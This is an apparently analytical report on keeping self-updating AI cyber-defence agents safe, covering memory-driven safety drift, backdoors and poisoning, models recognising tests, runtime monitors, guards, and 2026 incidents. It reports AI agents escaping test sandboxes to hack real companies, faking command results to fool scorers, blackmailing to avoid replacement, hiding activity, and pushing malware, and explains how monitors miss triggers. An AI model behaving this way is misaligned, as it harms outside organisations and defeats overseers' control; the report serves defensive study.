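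Shao and colleagues also gave eight models pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task could be unsafe in the second. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Half of the problem came from the tools themselves, and the rest came from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the optimised workflow raised that workflow's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

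*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become less careful because of what their memories contain or only because the memories make their prompts longer. The agents built up memories from harmless tasks only, and then received harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. An agent based on GPT-4o complied with 37% of the requests without memories, 51% with them, and 38% when the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore caused nearly all of the change. *MemEvoBench* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on agents succeeded much less often without the evolved memory.

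Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories recorded how to complete tasks but rarely when to refrain. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harmful behaviour but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests. A defender agent could develop either fault. It may isolate too readily and break R3 if it mostly remembers successful isolations, but it may wait too long and break R2 if the company adds many examples of false alarms.

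The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved steadily until round 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. A similar accident could happen in the company if a manager praised the agent for isolating a machine that later turned out to have been healthy.

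*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that could update themselves with identical agents that could not. The updating agents completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%) but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none. This contrast exaggerates the danger because the team's search procedure looked for tests that the updating agent would fail and the fixed one would pass. Across all the candidate tests that the search tried, the updating agents failed 32% and the fixed agents 24%. This smaller but still substantial difference is much better evidence of how often updates do harm. Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary use, however, because the candidates also came from a search for failures.

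A small change can cause a failure. In one of Das and colleagues' tests, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details from a document only on request instead of by default. A defender agent that wrote its own scripts could similarly make it optional to check whether a machine is the login server.

Most of these experiments measure how readily agents comply with harmful requests, which is only loosely related to how likely they are to shut down the wrong machine. Several of the models are also old by late 2026. But the effect appeared in all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested and in all three newer models in *SEABench*. A company should therefore expect it in a new model until tests with a full memory show otherwise.

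### Attackers who shape what the system learns

An attacker can also cause unwanted changes on purpose, because an agent that learns in use learns partly from what attackers do. An intruder could set off harmless alerts on the same machine every night for a month. Each time the agent isolated the machine, staff would record the isolation as a mistake, and the weekly retraining would teach the agent to ignore such alerts. The intruder could then begin the real attack.

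*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes a more indirect method, in which an attacker manipulates the data of one training round so that the system learns less in later rounds. The study evaluates six such attacks in 4,480 simulations on image data. The company could miss an attack like this, because the version trained on the manipulated data could pass its tests while the harm appeared in later versions.

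An attacker who can tamper with the agent before or during its release can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. The Cardiff University doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) demonstrated three ways to do this without controlling the whole training process. One corrupts the software component that stores training examples. Another alters the finished weights before installation. The third uses a hardware weakness called Rowhammer to flip individual bits in the computer's memory while the agent is running.

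The manipulated agents performed well as long as the trigger was absent, so they could pass standard validation. They also evaded leading methods for removing backdoors. Vyas tested them in a simple grid world and in Atari games, and left cyber defence to future work. The principle should also apply to defender agents, since they use the same kind of neural network, but these results don't provide a success rate for them.

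Ordinary tests are very unlikely to find such a trigger. Suppose the trigger is one combination of alert counts on eight machines, and each count is equally likely to take any of ten values. The combination then appears by chance in 1 of 100 million observations. A week of testing on one range, with 84 two-hour runs and an observation every 30 seconds, produces 20,160 observations and has a 0.02% chance of including the combination. An attacker who knows the combination only has to cause the right alerts to activate the behaviour.

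### Models that recognise a test

The cyber agencies warned in joint guidance that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. Researchers have measured whether language models can recognise a test and whether their behaviour changes when they do.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed an ordinary chat. Test environments for agents often contain obvious signs that they are tests, such as invented company names or an empty inbox, and cyber ranges also contain many such signs.

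Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In an Anthropic experiment from the same year, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional company's employee who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because something else may have influenced both what the model said and what it did. The scenario was also extreme. The opposite mistake matters too. In several incidents in 2026, models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation.

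Suppose a defender agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1.9%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in service will be 10%. Running a hundred times as many tests would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise.

### What a larger test before release would catch

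More testing helps most when the weakness already exists and testers can create the situation that exposes it. The Cardiff agent had such a weakness. Its developers would have learned little from another thousand games against B-line, but training one new attacker would have exposed the problem. Testers can also easily find out before release whether accuracy depends on mixing old and new malware, by testing only on samples newer than the training data.

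Testers can simulate the likely effect of a technique that nobody has invented yet. With the original actions, even a learned attacker never disrupted the server against King and colleagues' defender, so more games with those actions would not have revealed the defender's trouble with stealthy exploits. Lowering the detection rate from 95% to 10% might have revealed it, even if testers didn't know how a future attacker would avoid detection.

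Forgetting and self-modification are harder to test because the version that will fail does not exist yet. The maker could rehearse a year of updates on old records and repeat the same attacks after each one. This would have exposed the parking agents' forgetting at the first change of task. But the rehearsal would have to be long enough, since the customer-service agent would have passed one of 50 rounds. The events of the coming year will also differ from those in the records, and the maker may change how it selects updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a benchmark can miss drift after such a change in selection, even if it records every update.

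A planted trigger and a tendency to recognise tests are present at release, but a larger test of the usual kind would probably miss them. The company would do better to look for a trigger by checking where the weights and training software came from and examining the model's internal activity. It could make tests harder to recognise by replaying real incidents from its own computer network, because these contain fewer signs of a test.

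Tests before release cannot find manipulated data that an attacker supplies later, or a bit that flips in memory after installation. A bit flip in memory would leave the approved weights file on disk intact, so the company would have to check the copy running in memory.

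## Monitoring and limiting a system while it runs

Some failures appear only after installation, so a company needs ways to notice them as they happen or limit the damage. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the system's inputs or behaviour leave the expected range. It can react to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it makes mistakes. A guard blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. It is much more reliable than a monitor, but only for rules that a simple program can check.

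### Flagging what never happened in training

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes a monitor that researchers at Vanderbilt University built for defender agents. Suppose a network is in state s, the agent takes action a, and the network then moves to state s′. The team calls this change out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the agent's training, if

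Pr((s, a) → s′) < ρ

where Pr is the probability of the change in the training data and ρ is a threshold. For example, an intruder might gain full control of a database server just as the agent is inspecting a staff computer. If that combination hardly ever came up in training, the monitor raises an alarm.

To build the monitor, the team had a trained defender play 10,000 games of 100 steps in CAGE 2 against each of two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and recorded every state, action and following state. A neural network stores these records and works much like a table of how often each state followed a given state and action. While the defender is running, the monitor looks up each new change of state in the table for the attacker the defender is facing.

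The number of flagged games depended heavily on the threshold ρ. With ρ at 0.00001, the monitor flagged at least one change in all 1,000 test games against Meander and in 782 of 1,000 against B-line, although it had records of both attackers. Almost every game probably contains a change that happened only a few times in a million training steps. The team therefore set ρ to zero, so that the monitor flags only changes that never occurred in training. It then flagged 15 games against Meander and one against B-line.

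The team then tested the monitor on the attacker that switches from Meander to B-line during the game. The monitor raised an alarm one step after the switch. The defender restored the affected machine to a known clean state, then switched one step later to the policy it had learned against B-line. With these responses, each game had at most two flagged changes. When the team removed the restore step, the alarms continued even after the defender changed policy, because the network kept moving into states that the monitor had never recorded. The team also removed everything the defender had learned about B-line, to imitate an unknown attacker. The monitor still detected the switch promptly but flagged many more changes per game.

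The method is meant to hand unfamiliar situations over to human experts, but no person took over in these tests. The defender restored machines automatically, which would interrupt people's work in a real office. The results support the claim that the monitor can detect a change of attacker in a simulator, but they don't show whether a person who receives the alarm would have enough time and information to act on it.

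Another limitation is that the monitor detects unfamiliar situations, not bad decisions. A new backup routine may set off the alarm although the agent is behaving well, and an agent that often shut down healthy machines in training can keep doing so without setting it off. The records also describe only one version of the agent, so a company that retrains its agent every week would have to collect them again each time. Collecting them took the Vanderbilt team about 27 hours per attacker. A monitor rebuilt from the new records treats the new version's habits as normal, including any bad ones. Running last week's monitor on this week's agent would show how much the agent's behaviour had changed, but not whether it had improved.

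Later work has made the alarms more informative. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to infer the attacker's latest action, which the defender can't see directly. One network compares two successive observations and, given the defender's own action, infers what the attacker could have done to explain the difference. Another translates the result into a named action and a target. The predicted action and machine were both correct 95% of the time against the B-line attacker and 78% against Meander, which chooses its targets more randomly. When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, accuracy was 84% without extra training.

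The predicted subnet was right at least 95% of the time in all three cases. A person who takes over from the agent would find this prediction much more useful than an alarm that only reports something unusual. But the training needed 10,000 examples per attacker, labelled with the attacker's true actions. A simulator can supply these labels, but a company rarely knows exactly what an intruder did. If the system has no learned model of the attacker, it records the events for later analysis. Samaddar and colleagues have tested the method only in CAGE 2, so it is unclear how many false alarms either system would raise on a real network.

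### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter so much because bad decisions are rare. Suppose the company's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and one of them is bad. A monitor that detects 95% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.95 real ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If staff need ten minutes to examine each alarm, they will spend almost 17 hours a day on them and will probably soon start dismissing alarms without reading them.

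Improving the detection rate barely changes this. The company gains far more by reducing false alarms or by checking fewer decisions:

| What the company checks | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 100 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| All 10,000, with perfect detection | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| All 10,000, with two monitors that must agree | 1 | 0.90 | 47% |
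| Only the day's 20 shutdowns, if the bad decision is one of them | 0.19 | 0.95 | 83% |

The figures for two monitors assume that their errors are independent, but both would probably react to the same unusual backup, so the benefit would be smaller. Checking only shutdowns doesn't depend on that assumption or require a better monitor. It helps with R3, which concerns healthy machines, but it can't catch cases where the agent waits while an intruder is at work, because those are among the other 9,980 decisions, which aren't checked.

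By this standard, the Vanderbilt monitor did well in its simulator. If each of the 15 flagged games against Meander contained one flagged step, the monitor flagged 0.015% of steps, which would mean 1.5 alarms a day at 10,000 decisions a day. However, those games used the same 13 machines and attacker as the training. In a real office, people install programs, plug in devices and change their working hours, so the monitor would encounter far more unfamiliar events.

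### Alarms for gradual change

Checking decisions one at a time may not reveal that the agent is slowly getting worse. To detect this drift, a company can track a score, such as the agent's confidence in each decision, and test whether recent scores still resemble earlier ones. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating an ordinary statistical test for long enough will eventually produce a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the company has a 51% chance of at least one within two weeks.

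*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The detector needs a reference set of scores from normal operation. It ranks each new score against this set, from 0 (lower than all of them) to 1 (none higher). As long as nothing changes, the ranks average about one half.

The detector then places imaginary bets on whether the ranks will be high or low, starting with $1. In simplified form, each bet multiplies the money by

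1 + η × (p − ½)

where p is the rank of the new score and η is the size and direction of the bet. With η = 1, a rank of 0.8 multiplies the money by 1.3 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If the scores have not changed, no way of betting makes money on average. It then follows from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The detector raises its alarm at $20, so its false-alarm probability is at most 5%. If the scores shift and every rank is 0.8, the money passes $20 after twelve bets.

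The full formula also deducts a small charge from each bet, because a limited reference set describes normal scores only approximately. Over a long quiet period, these charges can use up most of the money, which made an earlier version of the method slow to react to late changes. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues divide the first dollar among many imaginary gamblers who start at different times and keep their shares in cash until then. The shares still add up to one dollar, so the 5% limit still holds unless the reference set is misleading, and the user sets the small chance of that in advance.

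In a test that switched from clean photographs to badly corrupted ones after 8,000 pictures, the new detector raised the alarm after a median of 51 corrupted pictures, compared with 245 for the earlier method. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make 51 in about seven minutes. A subtler change would take longer to detect, since the proven limit on the average delay rises at least fourfold when the shift is half as strong. The detector can also miss a change that doesn't affect the chosen score.

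The 5% guarantee assumes that normal scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Office networks violate this assumption because staff arrive at nine, backups run at night, and one alert is often followed by many similar ones. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a detector of the same family on five real data sets, including weather, traffic and electricity records. It raised alarms in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, when a 5% rate would be about seven. On artificial data that met the assumption, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

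In another test, Han and Qu used artificial data without any drift, but this time the scores came from a program that kept adjusting itself. All 60 runs raised alarms. The detector was reacting to the behaviour of the whole learning loop, though Han and Qu did not establish which part was responsible. A company that retrains its agent during use could get the same result on a network that hasn't changed.

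The automatic response to these alarms then made the forecasts much worse. Each alarm made the forecasting program adapt faster, and repeated alarms kept it adapting quickly during one difficult episode in the weather data. Its peak error was twelve times as large as without the detector. With two other forecasting models, the error grew so large that the experimenters' safety limit ended all six runs. A simple rule that reduced the influence of extreme values provided most of the benefit, although it had no statistical guarantee.

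The company should probably investigate when a drift alarm goes off, rather than let the alarm trigger retraining or shutdowns automatically. It should also measure the false-alarm rate on its own network. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports how often its detector raised false alarms on test data, but does not claim a proven limit on the false-alarm rate that holds indefinitely.

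Replacing the model can also make the monitor's threshold unreliable, because the old model's scores may not be comparable with the new one's. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a document-search system with a target miss rate of at most 10%. After a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate was 9.9% when the developers set the threshold with fresh data from the new model, but 16.4% when they used the old model's scores. Even with fresh data, repeated updates require a stricter limit on the risk of error in each one. If the developers accept a 5% risk each time they reset the monitor, they have a 93% chance of at least one error in 52 weekly updates. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, they can allow only about 0.1% per update.

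### Simplex and shields

A monitor is more useful if something safe can take over when it raises an alarm. Engineers of aircraft, vehicles and industrial machines often use a design called Simplex for this. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. It has three parts:

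- a high-performance controller, often a learned one, that nobody has verified
- a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the monitor switches to the fallback when the system approaches an unsafe region. It must switch while the fallback can still succeed. For example, if a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the brakes while an obstacle is still more than 40 metres away. If the monitor and the brakes work correctly, the car will stop in time whatever the learned controller was about to do. Engineers can then replace the learned controller without repeating the whole safety argument.

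A shield lets the learned agent choose its actions but removes individual actions that could lead to a violation. In cyber defence, the idea dates back to at least 2021, when Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee's *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* proposed an agent whose decision loop includes a program that checks each decision against safety and security requirements.

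In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) calculated a shield for a small network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The shield enforces two rules: at least three machines must keep running, and the database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed at the same time. The two sides take turns, and the attacker may make at most two destructive moves.

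The calculation starts with all situations that already break a rule and works backwards. It adds every situation in which the attacker can move into that set, and every situation in which all the defender's moves lead into it. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. From any situation outside the final set, the defender always has at least one move that stays outside it, and the shield permits only such moves.

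The shield has to look ahead like this because an action that breaks no rule now can let the attacker cause a violation on the next move. Suppose one of the five machines is already isolated and the attacker controls another. If the defender isolates a third machine, three are still running, so it has broken no rule. But the attacker can then destroy the machine it controls, leaving only two. The shield would therefore stop the defender from isolating the third machine.

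Of the 150,000 possible situations, 100,000 already broke a rule and 26,270 more allowed the attacker to force a violation. The remaining 23,730 were safe, including the starting position. Hsain and Almuhammadi tried four variations of the network and the rules, and the defender could keep the rules in all of them. When attacker and defender both learned to play within the shield, 80.7% of machines stayed clean on average in a variant without a forgotten remote-access connection, but only 22.7% did in one with many more connections. Both defenders obeyed every rule, so the shield's guarantee did not reflect this difference.

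The method would be hard to apply to 40 machines. With five possible conditions per machine, there are 5⁴⁰ combinations, about 9 followed by 27 zeros, before counting whose turn it is. The method also assumes that the shield has accurate data on the condition of every machine, including those the attacker has secretly compromised. A real company doesn't have this data.

### A guard for the forty machines

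The company can avoid both difficulties for R1, because that rule depends only on what the agent does. A small guard between the agent and the network is enough. It works like this:

1. The agent sends the guard a request that names an action and a machine.
2. If the action would take the login server out of service, the guard rejects it unless a member of staff has approved it.
3. If the action would take any other machine out of service, the guard counts how many it has taken out in the past 60 minutes. If the count is already three, it holds the request until somebody approves it.
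4. In all other cases, the guard carries out the action and records the time.

The guard never carries out a fourth shutdown within an hour without approval, whatever the agent requests. This limit doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices, so it holds after every weekly update. It would hold even if the agent had false memories or picked machines at random. The company therefore has to prove the guard correct only once.

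The proof depends on some conditions outside the code. The agent must be able to act only through the guard, so it can't have its own administrator password. It must not be able to change the guard, and the guard's list of machines must be correct. If the company moves its login service to a new machine and forgets to update the list, the guard will protect the old machine instead of the new one.

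Even a perfect guard enforces only the rule as written. R1 allows three shutdowns an hour, so a faulty agent that starts at seven in the evening could switch off all 39 other machines by seven the next morning without breaking the rule. The company could add a rule that no more than six machines may be out of service at once. This rule is just as easy to check and would limit the damage from a bad update to six machines.

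The guard can't ensure R2, because blocking actions doesn't make the agent detect an intrusion. An agent that always waits would satisfy R1 but never contain an intrusion. The guard could start a containment itself, but it would first have to detect the intrusion, and it would make its own errors. R3 poses the same difficulty, since the guard would have to determine whether a machine is healthy. It could require two separate alerts before any shutdown, but a healthy machine may produce two alerts during a backup.

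R1 can make R2 harder to meet. If ransomware reaches ten machines at once, the guard lets the agent isolate three and holds the other seven requests for approval. The agent then meets the 30-minute limit only if someone approves those requests in time. This may still be a sensible compromise, because the same delay protects the company when the agent mistakes a software update for ransomware.

### Runtime checks for language-model agents

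Developers now use similar guards for agents built on language models, and several teams have measured how well they work. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a guard with a plan that a program checks in advance. A language model first translates an organisation's written policy into formal rules, which people then correct. Under one airline rule, the agent may cancel a booking only after confirming that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights.

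For each task, the agent writes a plan, and a verifier checks whether any path through it could break a rule. If so, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. During the task, a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders and files, with four language models. No task contained a rule violation, while the other methods kept the rules in at most 93% of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the results were as follows:

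| Tasks | Best alternative: completed without a violation | Cost per task | Soteria: completed without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | $0.34 | 88.0% | $0.80 |
| Shop | 46.5% | $0.37 | 90.4% | $0.64 |
| Files | 11.6% | $0.97 | 18.6% | $0.43 |

The perfect score comes from the monitor. With checked plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules in 20% of the airline tasks because it didn't always follow its plan. The score measures whether the agent follows the same rules the monitor enforces, so it can't reveal a missing or badly written rule. The team found and corrected some of these problems while reviewing the results. An agent can also follow every rule and still fail its task, which is the difference between R1 and R2. On the file tasks, the agent never broke a rule but finished fewer than one task in five.

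Whether a guard helps or hinders the agent seems to depend on what happens after it blocks an action. In the shop and file tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with no checks than with any of the three rival checking systems. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) similarly reports that checks stopped forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks can raise the success rate when they prevent a mistake the agent couldn't have undone. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that no current system reliably gets from safe individual actions to a safely completed task at scale.

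Rules can also be too broad. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study by Katsaros in which general-purpose rules triggered on 29.3% of harmless runs. If a defender agent handled 100 harmless events a day, rules like that would interrupt it about 29 times.

The added cost and delay depend mainly on whether a program or another language model does the checking. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge risky requests from a coding agent to the operating system. It made an average of 7.8 judgements per task, which raised the cost by 38% and the time by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds, or about six seconds per judgement. A rule-based system in the same comparison cost nothing extra and added very little time. A six-second delay is acceptable for a defender with 30 minutes to contain an intrusion, but not for one that has to act every five seconds.

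*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for combining such methods in vehicles, drones and robots. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models. Under the agenda, they may interpret data, draft specifications and suggest tests, but they don't control the machine directly. Other tools check their output wherever somebody can define what "correct" means. An explicit description of the world, which ordinary software can check, sits between the model and the rest of the system.

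In the company's case, a language model could read the logs and report that machine 12 is probably compromised, with the evidence, a confidence level and an expiry time. If the evidence were contradictory, the model would have to report "unknown". A simple program would then decide what to do. Using a simple program makes the decision much easier to check, but the report may still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a Simplex layer, in which a verified safe controller takes over when the running system violates a constraint.

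### The missing fallback

Cyber defence has no obvious candidate for that safe controller. Braking a car or landing a drone is usually safer than carrying on, but a defender agent that stops acting leaves the intruder free to continue. If the agent instead disconnects an important server, it causes the kind of disruption an intruder might want.

Test results don't settle whether acting or doing nothing is less harmful. In CAGE 2, doing nothing was much worse than a simple restoring rule, but in the Swedish range test it was better than acting on every alarm. Which is better depends on how much damage the attacker does, how many alarms are false, and how much harm it does to interrupt people's work. A company may not know any of these during an attack.

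Simulators can hide the problem by giving the fallback few consequences. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the software replaces an invalid defensive action with no action and applies a penalty, and a defender that takes too much of the network offline loses the game. The Vanderbilt team's fallback was to restore the affected machine. If the company connected that response to the monitor with 100 false alarms a day, its agent would try to restore each of the 40 machines two or three times a day. The guard would block some of these attempts, but it would send them to staff instead.

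The most common response to an alarm is to hand over to a person, which works best when alarms are rare and someone is on duty. Even then, the company has to decide in advance what the agent does while it waits.

That decision can differ between machines. Isolation is a reasonable fallback for a staff computer because it is easy to reverse. For the login server, the company could keep the service running, block only new administrator connections and call for help. Both choices limit the harm if the alarm turns out to be false, though neither is as safe as a stopped car.

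The company could also keep an older version of the agent as the fallback, because it has a longer record in service. This would help if the latest update caused the problem, but much less if a new kind of attack set off the monitor, because the older version is even less likely to have encountered that kind of attack in training.

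## Incidents in testing and in service

An incident shows that a guard, a monitor or a fallback failed, and usually how, whereas tests and calculations can suggest how one might fail. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Although none of these models was defending a network, they were autonomous agents working behind controls meant to contain them, so the cases provide some evidence of how far a company can rely on such controls.

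### OpenAI's test in July 2026

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left out the filters that normally block dangerous activity because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the models, which could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages.

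They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems. In a forensic analysis cited by the news site The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

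Three days after the disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that a test with safeguards switched off "does not reflect normal deployment conditions", but it still treated the case as a warning about agents in general. The agency doesn't mention an investigation of its own, so its statement doesn't independently confirm what happened.

The failure looks less sudden in the technical report that OpenAI published later. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the package service since May, and on 26 May they used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator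 control of it.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw. By the formula for clean tests, three failed attempts rule out only a success rate above 63%, and only if the attempts were independent. OpenAI would have done better to follow Littlewood and Wright's cautious rule and assume that the fix had changed nothing.

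The monitor's alarm on 27 June was correct. The weak point was the handover to people, which is also the most common fallback for a defender agent. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but its engineers improved the monitoring after studying this incident, and the next incident may look different.

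The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting results by unintended means.

A defender agent could come under similar pressure. If the guard holds back most of its requests during a ransomware attack, the agent may have no permitted way to meet R2, and a very persistent one might look for a way around the guard. The company should test the agent on some intrusions where it can't meet R2 by permitted means, to see whether it waits for staff or starts probing the guard. The proof that the guard enforces R1 assumes that the agent can act only through the guard, and OpenAI had made much the same assumption about its package service.

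METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Many tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked, though the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is a good reason for a company to have the guard, rather than the agent, record what the agent did.

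The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, mostly in that week, and excluded how well the safeguards had worked. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI for an explanation of why the controls failed.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review had found three incidents by the day after it began. A fourth, from January, turned up in August among transcripts that the first search had missed.

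In all four, Anthropic had given a model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access. A configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so these models did not need to break out of anything. They behaved quite differently once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it belonged to the exercise.
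- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the system was real. In most replays of the run it carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
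- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

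In the experiments behind the revision, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual responses that the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised them as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as often as before. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route.

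Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last message it had received restated which systems were in scope, but it stopped in 40% when that message came three turns earlier. These figures come from one model that was already deep into an attack, so they don't carry over directly to a defender. They are still a strong reason to enforce R1 with a guard instead of a sentence in the agent's instructions.

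Anthropic also ran its monitors on the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, can repeat the model's mistakes if they rely on its explanation, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in the four incidents. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) summarises a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents edited their earlier activity to look harmless after people had raised the alarm. Most of the harmful activity in that test also came from Mythos 5, so the lack of concealment in the four incidents is weak evidence about how the model would behave in another case.

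Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed behaviour this serious, although the company had reported milder forms of it. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, but it now has such a test. In this test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated before doing harm that the environment was simulated, correctly in this case, so the 30% rate does not predict their behaviour on a real network. Turning an incident into a test like this is probably the best use of it, since the maker can repeat the test on every later version.

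### Counting the cases

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's to a configuration error, and Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of these cases, records that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

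The UK AI Security Institute's case had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it. Someone spotted the malware and warned the project.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | What brought it to light |
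|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | An alarm at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 30 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 4 August | The institute's own report |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | A press report |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | September | Preparation of transcripts for METR |
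| Google | May | September | Questions from a newspaper |

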